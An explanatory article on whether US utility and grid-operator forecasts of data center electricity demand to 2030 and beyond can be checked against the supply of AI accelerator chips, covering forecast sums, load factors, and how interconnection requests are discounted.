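# Comparing US utility load forecasts with AI chip supply

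## What the two forecasts measure and why they are compared

A load forecast projects how much electricity the customers of a utility or regional power system will use in the coming years. US demand hardly grew for about two decades, but forecasters now expect it to rise, largely because of data centers, the buildings that house the computers behind internet services and artificial intelligence. *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) combines the forecasts of US utilities and grid operators and finds 166 gigawatts (GW) of growth in peak demand by 2030, about 15 times the peak load of New York City. It attributes roughly 55 percent of that growth to data centers.

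A second kind of forecast starts from the hardware. AI runs mostly on accelerators, chips specialized for the arithmetic of AI models. Market analysts project how many accelerators manufacturers will ship each year, and the maximum power draw of most of these chips is published or estimated. We can use these figures to estimate how much electricity AI data centers could use in 2030, without data from utilities. If the utilities together expect more AI load than the chips could draw, some of that load will not appear. London Economics, a consultancy, made this comparison in 2025 and found too few chips to account for the forecast load. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, reached the opposite conclusion in 2026 using a chip-based model, which Walton (2026) describes in *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW by 2033*.

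### Who makes load forecasts and what rests on them

Utilities forecast electricity demand in their own territories, using contracts, connection requests and past use. Grid operators, which run the power system across many utilities, use the utilities' information in their regional forecasts. PJM, the largest grid operator by population, covers 13 states and the District of Columbia, and ERCOT covers most of Texas. In California, a state agency makes a forecast for utilities and planners. Private analysts also produce forecasts for investors. Wilson and Meyer (2025), in *Forecasting for Large Loads*, a study for the nonprofit Energy Systems Integration Group, heard from 17 forecasting bodies and found that their methods for large customers differ widely and that few explain them fully.

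The traditional part of load forecasting is statistical. According to PJM's *Load Forecasting*, the operator runs 24 models for each of 19 zones, one for each hour of the day, and fits them to past load, weather, the economy and the appliances people own. These models work for households and shops but not for data centers, whose arrival follows neither population nor the local economy, so PJM's staff add data centers separately, based on what the local distribution companies tell them. The comparison with chip supply concerns this added part, because it starts from what customers say they will need.

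PJM uses the finished forecast mainly to buy capacity and plan transmission. In its capacity auctions, power plants and other suppliers commit years ahead to be available when the system needs them, and PJM bases the amount it buys on the forecast peak plus a safety margin. Its engineers also use the forecast to plan high-voltage lines up to 20 years ahead. Utilities use their own forecasts to decide which power plants to build or contract for, and in some cases to set capital budgets and argue for higher rates before their regulators.

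All of this has to happen well before the load exists. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact*, a large gas plant takes about four years to plan, finance and build, an average overhead transmission line takes more than ten, and the most recent US nuclear expansion took nearly two decades. Developers can build a data center much faster, so a utility that waited for the building to appear would be years late with the power. Utilities therefore spend based on the forecast, and US utilities raised their five-year spending plans by 20 percent in a single year.

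The forecast also affects what a utility earns. A regulated utility collects enough from its customers to cover its expenses plus a return on its investment, at a rate its regulator approves. The consultancy Charles River Associates, or CRA (2025), estimates a typical return on shareholders' money at around 10 percent and observes that "utilities make money by building things." If shareholders finance half of a $1 billion plant, they earn about $50 million a year. A high forecast can therefore raise a utility's profit by justifying more construction, which is one reason to want a check from outside the industry. This incentive doesn't show that the forecasts are too high, since utilities are also obliged to serve the customers who turn up and would fail to do so if they planned for too little.

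Customers carry much of the risk of a wrong forecast. Around 1970, forecasters in the Pacific Northwest extended two decades of 7 percent annual growth into the 1980s, and the Washington Public Power Supply System began building five nuclear plants to meet it. The demand never came, and the system finished only one plant. In 1983 it announced that it could not pay $2.25 billion of bonds, and some households in the region still pay for the abandoned reactors. A forecast that is too low can lead to blackouts, as in August 2020, when a heat wave pushed California's demand above planning targets and nearly half a million people lost power. Many utilities now require collateral and minimum payments from data center developers, which moves part of the risk of overbuilding onto them. *Beyond the Headlines* (Bertolacini, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by the data center developer CloudHQ,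 still lists unbuilt or delayed load as a key concern.

### Why chips limit the load

A data center without working chips draws almost no power. Wilson and colleagues cite a 450-megawatt (MW) data center whose demand fell within 36 seconds to 7 MW, less than 2 percent of the original load. Idle servers would have drawn much more. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) assume in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, that an idling AI server takes 20 percent of its maximum power. Most of the site's machines had therefore probably stopped drawing grid power altogether, and the remaining 7 MW was roughly the load of the building.

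The equipment therefore gives a way to estimate the load. Smith and colleagues start from shipments of servers and accelerators, calculate how many are in service each year, multiply by the average power of each type, and then add storage, networking, cooling and electrical losses. Accelerators come from few sources. Nvidia and AMD sell most of the graphics processors (GPUs) used as accelerators, and Google, Amazon and Meta design custom chips for their own data centers. Smith and colleagues report that the supply of dies, the pieces of silicon inside the chips, currently constrains the market. Developers can apply for any amount of power in any number of states, but they all draw on the same limited supply of chips.

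Adding up requests to different utilities can count the same data center more than once. Suppose a developer wants one 300 MW campus and applies to utilities in Ohio, Georgia and Texas, meaning to build wherever power comes first. Each application is genuine, but together they total 900 MW, and the developer will buy chips for only 300 MW. Wilson and Meyer found that developers commonly file several applications like this and generally do not tell one utility about their sites elsewhere, and that utilities rarely share customer data with one another. Some utilities have begun to require disclosure, but until that is general practice, each utility has to guess how much to discount its own 300 MW request. A national chip count avoids this problem because the developer buys the chips once.

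If there were too few chips, some of the forecast AI load could not exist, however much power customers have applied for. But plenty of chips would not show that the forecasts are right, because buyers may install them abroad, run them from power plants on their own sites, or leave them in storage for lack of electricity. A chip count also cannot show which utility has overestimated. It covers only the AI part of the load, and Smith and colleagues expect AI servers to account for 55 percent of US data center electricity in 2030, with the rest going to conventional servers, storage, networks and cooling.

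The 2030 chip supply figure is also a forecast. Smith and colleagues note that analysts' shipment estimates become especially uncertain beyond the period covered by existing orders, which is six months to two years. The advantage of the chip forecast is its independence from the utilities' figure, since an error in projecting chip production has no particular reason to match an error in judging which data center campuses will go ahead.

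### Five quantities called gigawatts

A watt measures the rate at which something uses electricity, and a watt-hour measures an amount of electricity. One GW is 1,000 MW, and a plant that runs at 1 GW for an hour produces one gigawatt-hour (GWh). The power industry, developers and chip analysts all quote gigawatts but often mean different things by them. The table shows a hypothetical campus with 100 MW of interconnection capacity.

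| Quantity | What it measures | Example campus |
|---|---|---|
| Interconnection capacity | The most power the campus asks the grid to be able to supply | 100 MW |
| Total facility power | Draw with all the computing equipment at its design load, cooling and losses included | 80 MW |
| IT capacity | The computing load the campus can serve by design, without cooling and losses | 70 MW |
| Peak demand | The highest power the campus actually draws in the year | 62.5 MW |
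| Average demand | The year's electricity divided by 8,760 hours | 50 MW |

At an average of 50 MW, the campus uses 50 MW × 8,760 hours = 438,000 MWh, or 438 GWh, a year. The 50 percent comes from Smith and colleagues, who estimate that data centers on average use about half of their interconnection capacity because operators want spare equipment and room for maintenance. They say that the figure is poorly documented and that the industry is trying to raise utilization. At 60 percent, the campus would average 60 MW, and the interconnection capacity in a national estimate would be a sixth lower for the same electricity.

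Load factor is average demand divided by peak demand, which here is 50 ÷ 62.5 = 80 percent. Data centers have high load factors because they run day and night. Dominion, the utility that serves much of Virginia's data center industry, reported 82 percent for its large data centers in 2024, and Duke Energy plans on 80 percent for new large customers. Bertolacini and colleagues estimate 30 to 40 percent for households.

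Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is a facility's total electricity use divided by the use of its computing equipment. Smith and colleagues put it at 1.145 for facilities that served AI equipment in 2024, so 70 MW of equipment needs 70 × 1.145 = 80 MW in all. The national average for all data centers that year was 1.45. At that ratio the same equipment would need 101.5 MW, more than the campus has asked the grid for. (PUE is a ratio of yearly totals, so using it for a single moment is an approximation; cooling takes a larger share on a hot afternoon.)

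Utilization figures of 80 percent and 50 percent can both be correct for this campus. The 80 percent figure is the load factor, which compares the campus's average load with its own peak. The 50 percent figure compares the average with the capacity the campus requested. *The Puzzle of Low Data Center Utilization Rates*, a short trade summary from Energy Central, gives the example of a site with a 90 percent load factor that uses about 72 percent of its true capacity because its peak reaches only four-fifths of that capacity. Wilson and Meyer also warn against confusing these figures with the share of time that servers spend computing. A server that computes a quarter of the time still draws power the rest of the time, so its computing time is not a direct measure of its load.

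Grid operators have to choose a single number for each campus in a forecast. In its 2026 forecast, PJM (2026) counted new data centers at 70 percent of their final capacity unless there was support for another figure. A campus that gave its final capacity as 100 MW would therefore count as 70 MW, which is between its actual peak and the size of its connection.

### Growth, totals, energy and peak

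The 166 GW is the forecast growth in peak demand from 2025 to 2030 across all types of customers. A chip count more naturally gives the total number of accelerators in service in 2030, including those that replaced older ones. If AI servers last five years on average, as Smith and colleagues assume, most of those running in 2025 will have retired by 2030, and shipments between those years will make up nearly all the servers in service. To compare those shipments with the utilities' growth figure, one has to subtract the AI load that already existed in 2025 from the load of the shipments or add it to the utilities' figure.

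Forecasts of energy and peak demand also differ. PJM's *Load Forecast Report* (2026) lists them separately, and POWER's *PJM Dials Back Near-Term Load Outlook but Maintains Steep Long-Term Growth Trajectory* reports that the forecast has summer peak growing by 3.6 percent a year over the decade and energy by 5.3 percent. Much of the difference comes from the high load factors of data centers. The US system runs at a load factor of about 60 percent because it must be able to meet demand in a few extreme hours. In a region with a peak of 100 GW and an average of 60 GW, data centers that add 10 GW to the peak and 8 GW to the average would raise the peak by 10 percent and energy by 13 percent.

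The same arithmetic can reveal a weak forecast. Wilson and colleagues divided national growth in average demand by growth in peak demand and got a load factor of 96 percent for the new load, far above what Dominion and Duke report. Part of the gap has causes other than weak forecasting, such as electric heating in New York, which adds energy in winter but nothing to the summer peak. Wilson and colleagues also suspect that some utilities assume load factors as high as 100 percent for large customers, which they call unrealistic.

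Press reports mix all of these quantities. The 207 GW in the title of Walton's article is a total for data centers alone in 2033, while the 166 GW is growth for all customers by 2030, so the two figures don't contradict each other. Dividing a figure in terawatt-hours (thousands of GWh) by 8,760, the number of hours in a year, gives only average demand, and estimating the peak or the interconnection capacity from it requires assuming a ratio. An announcement of a "1 GW campus" is also ambiguous. The campus might average 500 MW if the developer means interconnection capacity, but could draw 1,145 MW with everything running if the developer means IT capacity.

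## Adding up the utility and grid-operator forecasts

The federal government collects most US load forecasts but does not add them up. Utilities and grid operators file them on Form 714 with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales. Each of the 66 filers forecasts the summer peak, winter peak and annual electricity use for its planning area, the territory whose future demand it plans for. Grid Strategies, the consultancy where Wilson and Meyer work, calculated the 166 GW total and has published such a sum every year since 2023. In August 2026, the web page for the series, *Load Growth Forecast Reports*, still listed the November 2025 edition as the latest.

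### From 66 filings to 166 GW

In the 2025 filings, the planning areas' summer peaks add up to 829 GW for 2025 and 980 GW for 2030, a rise of about 150 GW. Wilson and colleagues then replaced one number. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), a grid operator in the central US, had filed 66 GW for 2030, but an October 2025 draft of its transmission plan had 82 GW. The newer figure raised the 2030 total to 995 GW and the growth to 166 GW. They use a newer forecast if the utility or operator has published it as final or is waiting only for formal approval, and they acknowledge that they may have missed some.

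Three grid operators account for nearly two-thirds of the forecast national growth. ERCOT expects its peak to rise by 53 GW, or 62 percent, in five years, while PJM expects 30 GW and SPP 24 GW. The national total therefore depends heavily on how these three treat requests from large customers. ERCOT had already cut 62 GW from the 2030 figures its transmission companies gave it. Without that cut, the forecast national growth would have been 228 GW.

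The same addition gives 24 GW for the filings of 2022, 38 GW for those of 2023 and 64 GW for those of 2024. John Wilson remembers thinking in 2023 that 38 GW was "huge," according to Latitude Media's *One US load growth estimate quadrupled in just two years*. The last increase, from 64 to 166 GW, exaggerates the change in a year because the 64 GW leaves out newer forecasts that utilities and operators published after filing. Grid Strategies had counted those forecasts in its 2024 report, which had a headline figure of 128 GW, according to RTO Insider's *Grid Strategies' 5-year Demand Growth Forecast Rises*. The forecast rose by about 30 percent in a year when measured from 128 GW, compared with 160 percent from 64 GW.

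The Texas filings show how such a lag arises. ERCOT's forecast for 2030 was 90.3 GW in both the 2023 and 2024 filings, then 138.9 GW in the 2025 filing. The 2024 filing apparently repeated the 2023 number, so the 2025 filing included two years of revisions. The filed national total for 2030 rose by 87 GW between 2024 and 2025, and ERCOT's revision accounts for more than half of that increase.

### Errors in the addition

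Simply adding up the forecasts filed with FERC gives the wrong total. FERC does not appear to check them, and Wilson and colleagues found numerous errors, such as figures in the wrong units. A peak that is a thousand times too high is easier to notice than overlap between planning areas, some of which lie inside others. If a grid operator files a peak of 100 GW and a utility in its territory files 15 GW, the 100 GW already includes the utility's customers, so adding the two counts those customers and their growth twice. FERC publishes no total that corrects for this, so Grid Strategies' staff used their own judgment to avoid the overlaps. This does not correct for a data center that is counted more than once because its developer applied to several utilities.

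The forecasts also date from different times, and PJM issued several within a year. After the forecast used in the 2025 filings, PJM posted an update in July 2025, which its *Load Forecast Development Process* marks as informational only. By September it was considering adjustments for large customers that could have added as much as 27 GW to its 2030 peak. Wilson and colleagues left these out but expected the PJM figure to rise soon. PJM issued its 2026 forecast early that year, and S&P Global (2026), a market data and research company, describes it as lower in the near term and significantly higher in the long term. The PJM part of the 166 GW is therefore out of date.

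PacifiCorp, a utility in the western US, no longer includes new data centers in its forecast because it expects them to bring their own power supply. Those data centers will still need chips if they open, so the utilities' 166 GW total is slightly too low for comparison with a count of chips.

The total is also higher than the load the country will see at any one moment, because areas peak at different hours and on different hot days. Within an area, companies report their actual peaks on a coincident basis, meaning that they add up loads from the same hour. This definition comes from Form 714 and is repeated in the *2025 LTRA Data Form Instructions* from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces reliability standards for the power system. But adding up the areas' peaks still combines loads from different hours. Suppose region A peaks at 100 GW when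 region B draws 50 GW, and region B peaks at 60 GW when region A draws 90 GW. The peaks add up to 160 GW, although the two regions together draw only 150 GW at either hour. Adding 10 GW of data centers that run constantly in region A raises both figures by 10 GW. The error therefore hardly affects the growth from data centers, which is what the comparison with chips uses. It can affect the growth from car charging or electric heating, whose load changes through the day and the year.

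The choice of season also slightly changes the forecast growth. In the same filings, winter peaks rise by 159 GW, from 720 GW to 879 GW, compared with 150 GW for summer before the SPP update. Grid Strategies uses summer because the national peak is higher then.

### How much of the growth is data centers

Form 714 does not say what kinds of customers make up the load. To find out, Wilson and colleagues went through the forecast documents that utilities and grid operators publish separately, and over three years they also asked forecasters at more than two dozen of these companies for details. They put data centers at about 90 GW of the growth to 2030, industry and manufacturing at 30 GW, and oil, gas and mining at perhaps 10 GW. Another 30 GW or so covers everything else, including electric heating, car charging and ordinary growth in homes and businesses. (The rounded parts add up to 160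 GW.)

The split rests partly on judgment. Wilson and colleagues found or inferred a usable breakdown for forecasts covering about 90 percent of national load, and they say the documents contain too little information for a finer national split or any split of energy use. The national data center share of 55 percent is also a poor guide to any one region, because forecasters differ widely in how much growth they expect from sources other than large customers. Many expect roughly no growth from homes, offices and vehicles, while some attribute as much as half of their growth to such sources. In California, data centers account for 2 GW of the 6.8 GW of growth that the grid operator expects, and electric vehicles and buildings account for 4.4 GW.

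Some of the other forecast growth looks less certain than the data center growth. Texas has about half of the industrial total, and 8 GW of that is for electrolyzers, which use electricity to make hydrogen from water. *Review of NERC's 2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (Brooks, Goggin and Wilson 2026), written for four environmental groups, reports that the whole country had only 116 MW of electrolyzers operating in 2024. The Texas forecast therefore implies about 70 times as much in one state by 2030. Congress has since tightened the deadline for the hydrogen tax credit, and projects must now begin construction by the end of 2027 to qualify. This doesn't affect the demand for AI chips, but it is a reason not to treat every part of the 166 GW as equally reliable.

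The 90 GW also includes demand from uses other than AI. Wilson and colleagues found no public utility forecast that tracks AI separately. They treat cryptocurrency mines as a type of data center, and Brooks and colleagues attribute about 7 GW of the growth in Texas alone to these mines. Mining machines use chips made only for mining, so a count of AI accelerators leaves them out. Miners can also move their equipment between sites easily, which makes it more likely that several forecasts include the same mine.

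London Economics added up the forecasts for its 2025 comparison and got 57 GW. Wilson and colleagues themselves think the utilities' 90 GW is about 25 GW too high, based on market analysts' estimates. The 90 GW is best read as the total that utilities and grid operators were planning for in 2025, after whatever discounts each had applied.

### Why the new load has a load factor of 96 percent

The filings also give annual energy use, which provides a check on the peaks. Including the SPP update, Wilson and colleagues put forecast growth in US electricity use between 2025 and 2030 at 1,394 TWh, or 32 percent. Without the update, their report gives 1,256 TWh and 29 percent. Spread over the 8,760 hours of a year, 1,394 TWh is an average of 159 GW. Dividing that by the 166 GW of peak growth gives the 96 percent load factor.

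Data centers cannot explain a load factor of 96 percent. If the 90 GW of data centers ran at Dominion's 82 percent and the other 76 GW at the US system's 60 percent, the new load would average 119 GW, for a load factor of 72 percent. That is probably too low, because factories and oil fields run more steadily than households, but it is far below 96 percent.

The same division can be done for each region:

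| Planning area | Growth in summer peak, 2025 to 2030 (GW) | Growth in energy (TWh) | Implied load factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT | 53.2 | 498 | 107% |
| PJM | 29.7 | 267 | 103% |
| SPP | 24.2 | 205 | 97% |
| MISO (central US) | 15.6 | 105 | 77% |
| All others | 43.3 | 319 | 84% |
| United States | 166.0 | 1,394 | 96% |

The load factor for a region's growth can exceed 100 percent because the table compares growth in energy over the whole year with growth in load at a single summer hour, whereas a single customer's average load cannot exceed its own peak. In New York, electric heating brings the figure for new load to 150 percent. In Texas, cryptocurrency mines routinely shut down at peak times and run the rest of the year, which adds energy but little peak. Heating cannot fully explain the high load factors in ERCOT and PJM. Both expect their winter peaks to grow faster than their summer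 peaks, by 58 GW in ERCOT and 31 GW in PJM, but using winter growth still gives a load factor of 98 percent for each. Outside these two regions the load factor is 86 percent, close to what Dominion and Duke report.

This pattern fits Wilson and colleagues' suspicion that some forecasters use unrealistic load factors for large customers. A data center with a 100 percent load factor would draw its maximum power in every hour of the year, with no drop during maintenance or quiet nights and no rise for extra cooling on hot afternoons. Wilson and Meyer note that historical data are lacking for many of these new types of facilities, so forecasters have little experience to check their assumptions against.

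The filings do not show whether the energy forecast is too high or the peak forecast too low. At a load factor of 80 percent, 166 GW of new peak demand would use 1,163 TWh a year, while 1,394 TWh would need a peak of 199 GW. The 33 GW difference is more than PJM's growth. Anyone who compares chip supply with the utilities' forecasts therefore has to choose between the energy and peak figures, and may get a different answer from each.

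### S&P's sum in terawatt-hours

S&P Global avoids part of this difficulty by adding up the utilities' forecasts for data centers alone, in units of energy. Its *US National Power Demand Study* (2025) calls the total "aggregate utility" and defines it as the sum of individual utilities' expectations of data center growth. The latest version appears in S&P Global's *Data center loads drive gas turbine orders to highest level since 2000* (2026), an article on a presentation by the company's analysts. A March 2026 survey of utility forecasts showed data centers using close to 1,350 TWh by 2035, compared with about 400 TWh in a February 2024 survey. The earlier survey covered only utilities in regions with a grid operator and excluded cryptocurrency. The article mentions neither limit for the 2026 survey, so some of the increase may come from a wider scope.

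Comparing this with Grid Strategies' figure requires converting energy to power and subtracting the use of existing data centers. S&P puts current use at around 100 TWh, which leaves growth of 1,250 TWh, or an average of 143 GW. At a load factor of 80 percent, that is 178 GW of new peak demand by 2035, about twice the 90 GW that Grid Strategies finds for 2030. The two sums are roughly consistent, but they aren't independent, because both draw on forecasts from many of the same companies.

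S&P's own analysts expect much less than the utilities, about 700 TWh in 2035, with 400 TWh if demand slows and more than 1,000 TWh if it grows as the utilities project. The article follows the survey total of 1,350 TWh with a list of the five largest regional markets, starting with PJM at 235 TWh and MISO at 115 TWh. The five add up to only 560 TWh, so they are very unlikely to be a breakdown of the survey total. They fit the 700 TWh outlook much better, so the 60 TWh listed for ERCOT is probably not the Texas utilities' own forecast.

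### NERC's ten-year totals

The other widely quoted sum comes from NERC. Its *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (2026) adds up forecasts for 23 areas and finds that over ten years summer peak demand will grow by 224 GW and winter peak demand by 245 GW. This sum has also risen steeply. NERC's figure for ten-year summer growth was 55 GW in its 2022 assessment, 80 GW in 2023 and 132 GW in 2024. The 2025 assessment was still the latest in October 2026, when a FERC official cited it at a joint meeting with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

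NERC's territory includes Canada and a small part of Mexico, which press reports often overlook. The Vanguard USA's *FERC tells NRC of 224 GW demand jump led by data centers* (2026), for example, presents the 224 GW as growth in US demand. Utility Dive reports that the 224 GW would raise the 2025 peak by 24 percent, which implies a 2025 peak of about 930 GW. That is 100 GW more than the 829 GW that Wilson and colleagues start from, and Canada presumably accounts for most of the difference.

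The ten-year growth forecast of 224 GW is only 58 GW more than the five-year US forecast of 166 GW, even though it covers twice as many years and a larger territory. Part of the reason is that forecasters place most of the growth in the first five years. In the data that NERC used, ERCOT's peak grows by 59 GW by 2035, just 6 GW more than Wilson and colleagues count for 2030. Forecasters rely on applications they already have, and fewer developers have applied for power in the 2030s. That seems to be changing. NERC collected its forecasts in July 2025 and reports that ERCOT and PJM have since prepared new ones, in which some near-term projects have slowed or not appeared while requests for later years continue to increase.

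NERC says it counts data centers only once they have moved past the speculative stage and made the commitments that grid planning studies require. Brooks and colleagues object that this test is looser than NERC's test for power plants, which must have completed all their studies and signed a connection agreement. Wilson co-wrote both this review and the 166 GW report, so the two are not independent judgments.

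A peak forecast can also include load that the grid operator expects to switch off. Under a 2025 Texas law, ERCOT can order large customers to cut their demand in an emergency. When NERC calculates whether Texas will have enough power plants, it assumes that such cuts can cover 50 GW of the 59 GW of growth. The chips in those data centers would still draw power the rest of the year, so a chip count should be compared with the full 59 GW, not the remaining 9 GW.

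### The sums side by side

The figures below differ in territory, unit and period, and only the two Grid Strategies rows for summer peak demand can be compared directly.

| Source | What the sum covers | Figure | Period | Date of forecasts and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | Summer peak, all customers, US | 166 GW of growth | 2025 to 2030 | Filings available by early fall 2025 plus one October update; published November 2025 |
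| Wilson and colleagues | Data centers' part of that peak | About 90 GW of growth | 2025 to 2030 | Same |
| Wilson and colleagues | Winter peak, all customers, US | 159 GW of growth | 2025 to 2030 | Same filings, without the update |
| Wilson and colleagues | Energy, all customers, US | 1,394 TWh of growth | 2025 to 2030 | Same filings, with the update |
| S&P Global | Energy, data centers, US | About 1,350 TWh in total | 2035 | Survey of March 2026; published August 2026 |
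| NERC | Summer peak, all customers, US, Canada and part of Mexico | 224 GW of growth | 2025 to 2035 | Forecasts of July 2025; published January 2026 |
| NERC | Winter peak, same territory | 245 GW of growth | Ten years | Same |

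## Discounting requests that will not become load

Forecasters had already heavily discounted the requests behind the 90 GW of data center growth. In August 2026 customers were asking to connect 474 GW to ERCOT's grid alone, about 90 percent of it for data centers, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026). That is more than five times ERCOT's record demand and nearly three times the growth that forecasters expect nationwide by 2030. Forecasters expect only part of this load to appear, but they differ on how far along a project must be before they count it and on how much to discount it after that.

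### How a request becomes load

A developer starts by asking a utility whether it could supply, say, 300 MW at a certain site, which the developer may not own yet. Engineers then do an interconnection study to work out which lines and substations the site would need. To continue, the developer posts a deposit or other financial security and signs a letter of agreement, a preliminary contract that lets the utility begin design work or order equipment at the customer's expense. The main contract, the electric service agreement, sets how much power the customer may take and when service can start, and often includes a minimum bill. The order varies by utility, and some leave out the letter of agreement.

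*Predicting the Unpredictable* (Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues), a forecast that the consultancy DNV made with two ERCOT forecasters, reports that developers estimate four to six years for planning and permits in Texas, followed by 1.5 to 2.5 years of construction.

Even a finished site takes time to reach its peak load. Rosenberg and colleagues used meter readings from 54 data centers in Texas. Half began computing within three months of first drawing power, but a tenth of the large cloud companies' sites took more than 1,000 days. Load then rose for a year or two, and peak demand leveled off at 40 to 50 percent of the connection the site had obtained. At that level, a finished campus with a 300 MW connection would peak at 120 to 150 MW, compared with 210 MW under PJM's default of 70 percent.

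The lower figure may not hold for new AI campuses. It comes from sites that have operated for at least four and a half years, so they opened before the AI boom. The full sample of 54 sites includes 13 cryptocurrency mines and only six AI sites. A company that has filled a building with expensive accelerators also has a stronger reason to use them heavily.

Forecasters start counting load at different points along this path. Texas utilities must report every project of 25 MW or more in their pipelines, including those they have only discussed with a developer, according to Energy Central's *ERCOT says Texas demand could quadruple but cautions forecast may be inflated*. PJM now wants a service obligation or a construction commitment before it counts load in the next few years. American Electric Power (AEP), which owns utilities in 11 states, counts customers' commitments. PacifiCorp leaves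 out new data centers.

### Why one project appears in several queues

Applying for power is a small burden compared with waiting for it. The newsletter On Energy, from the energy analytics firm Enverus, reports on 5,901 completed transmission upgrades in four markets. The slowest tenth took at least 54 to 62 months from authorization to service, not including the application and studies. A developer who can put up a building in two years has good reason to apply before choosing a site, and to apply in several places.

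The developer who files for one 300 MW campus in three states might have an independent 50 percent chance of getting power in time from each utility. The chance that at least one utility delivers would then be 87.5 percent (1 − 0.5³), and the expected load would be 300 × 0.875 = 262.5 MW, or 29 percent of the 900 MW requested. If each utility considered only its own chance of delivering and counted half of its request, the three forecasts would total 450 MW.

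If power becomes scarcer and the chance at each utility falls to 20 percent, the developer needs nine applications for roughly the same odds (1 − 0.8⁹ = 87 percent). The requests now add up to 2,700 MW for the same campus, and the share that becomes load drops below 10 percent. A forecaster who kept using the previously measured rate of 29 percent would predict 780 MW, about three times too much. A queue can therefore grow because power is harder to get, even if developers plan no more data centers than before. Henry's *Large Load Update* reports that the load under study in Texas rose from just under 72 GW to over 200 GW between two reviews 11 months apart.

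Developers also ask for more than they will use. A customer who later wants a second 200 MW may have to go to the back of the queue, so requesting the full amount at the start is safer. On Energy describes the same behavior among gas turbine buyers. GE Vernova, a large manufacturer, has commitments for 116 GW of turbines, made up of 53 GW of firm orders and 63 GW of reserved production slots. The firm share fell from about 54 to 46 percent in a year because new reservations came in faster than customers converted old ones.

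Some projects will fail because there will not be enough power plants to supply them. The consultancy Ascend Analytics expects more than 80 percent of the new large loads seeking a connection in Texas to have no matching power plants by 2030 (Wilden, 2026, *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth*). Even a developer who has filed only one request and owns the land may not get power in time.

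### Requiring commitments

PJM tightened its rules in July 2025 and used them in its January 2026 forecast. POWER reports that PJM counts a project due within three years only if it has a construction commitment or an electric service obligation, meaning the utility has undertaken to serve it. PJM can include later load without such documents, but reduces it according to the likelihood of completion.

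With the new rules, PJM cut its forecast for the 2028 summer peak by 4,414 MW, or 2.6 percent. Vetting explains only part of this cut. In PJM's breakdown for summer 2026, revisions to large loads lowered the forecast peak by 0.7 percent, revisions to the economic forecast by 0.5 percent and revisions to electric vehicles by 0.1 percent. If the 2028 cut divides in the same proportions, large loads account for about 2.4 GW of it.

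The cut shrinks to 1,630 MW by 2031, and the forecast ten-year growth rate is 3.6 percent a year, up from 3.1 percent in PJM's previous forecast. A comparison in 2030 falls outside the three-year window, so it depends more on the probabilities than on the contracts. The probabilities are estimates that cannot yet be checked against what developers build.

AEP counts 24 GW of customer commitments by 2030, about an eighth of its 190 GW queue. Rosenberg and colleagues say that earlier AEP and ERCOT forecasts overestimated growth. They cite a February 2026 news report that AEP had halved its data center forecast and that manufacturers still considered it inflated. Manufacturers help pay for the grid through their bills, so they have an interest in a low forecast.

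### One 10 GW list, five forecasts

In April 2026 the Texas queue held 445.8 GW of requests, according to ERCOT (2026). Developers had not submitted any studies for 321 GW. ERCOT was reviewing another 93.7 GW, 22 GW had met its requirements after the review, 3.2 GW had approval to draw power but had not started operating, and 5.9 GW was running. For a realistic example, suppose a utility has 10 GW of requests spread across these stages in the same proportions. The last column assumes that new sites will peak at 45 percent of the connection they request, the middle of Rosenberg and colleagues' range.

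| What the forecaster counts | Requested load (GW) | Expected peak (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Every request | 10.0 | 4.6 |
| Projects that have submitted studies | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Projects that have met the requirements after review | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Projects with approval to draw power | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Projects already running | 0.1 | 0.1 |

(For sites already running, ERCOT uses the highest load they have reached, as ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) explains, so the example takes nothing off them.)

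The forecast depends far more on the choice of stage than on how full the sites are assumed to be. Moving from the first row to the third cuts the requested load by 93 percent, while assuming the sites will be 45 percent full roughly halves the remainder. Applying AEP's ratio of one-eighth would give about 1.3 GW, between the second and third rows.

A forecaster who followed PJM's approach would count 0.7 GW for the next three years and add part of the other 9.3 GW later. With a 20 percent chance of completion, the forecaster would add 1.9 GW, for a long-term total of 2.6 GW. At 30 percent, the total would be 3.5 GW. Raising the estimated probability by ten points therefore adds 0.9 GW, more than all the committed projects on the list.

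A forecast that counts only contracted requests will tend to be too low for the later years, because a developer who will open a campus in 2030 may well not have signed a contract by 2026.

### The Texas forecast of 2026

In an earlier dispute like this one, ERCOT thought its forecast was too high because a 2023 state law required it to include requests that a utility had vouched for in a signed letter. It removed part of the load backed by such letters and part of the data center load, based on what had happened to earlier projects, and moved start dates back by 180 days, S&P Global reported. On June 5, 2025, the Public Utility Commission of Texas, which oversees ERCOT, let it use the lower numbers for transmission planning (Haesler 2025, *2025 RTP Load Update*).

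Rosenberg and colleagues criticize that method, although two of them work for ERCOT. It applied the success rate of projects that started between 2022 and 2024 to a list in which many large projects had start dates from 2027 to 2032. Most of those later projects came with no information to verify them. Projects further off have more time to fall through, so that rate is probably too high for them.

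A 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, then led to new rules on what utilities must report. ERCOT filed the first forecast under those rules on April 15, 2026. It projected that peak demand would reach 278 GW in 2029 and 368 GW in 2032, more than four times the record at the time of 85.5 GW. ERCOT's own base forecast for 2032, which covers the economy, electric vehicles, rooftop solar and large customers already connected, was only 111 GW, according to *ERCOT sees surge in power demand by 2030s amid data center growth* (Sinha, 2026). The other 256 GW came from the utilities' reports, and Energy Central attributes 228 GW of that to data centers.

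When it published the forecast, ERCOT (2026) wrote that it was "not a prediction of what will be built," and its chief executive, Pablo Vegas, said it was higher than expected growth. The near-term figures were already evidence that the forecast was too high. It put the 2026 peak at 112 GW, while ERCOT's separate projection for that summer was 90.5 to 98 GW, as Utility Dive reported. The grid's actual record that July was 91.3 GW.

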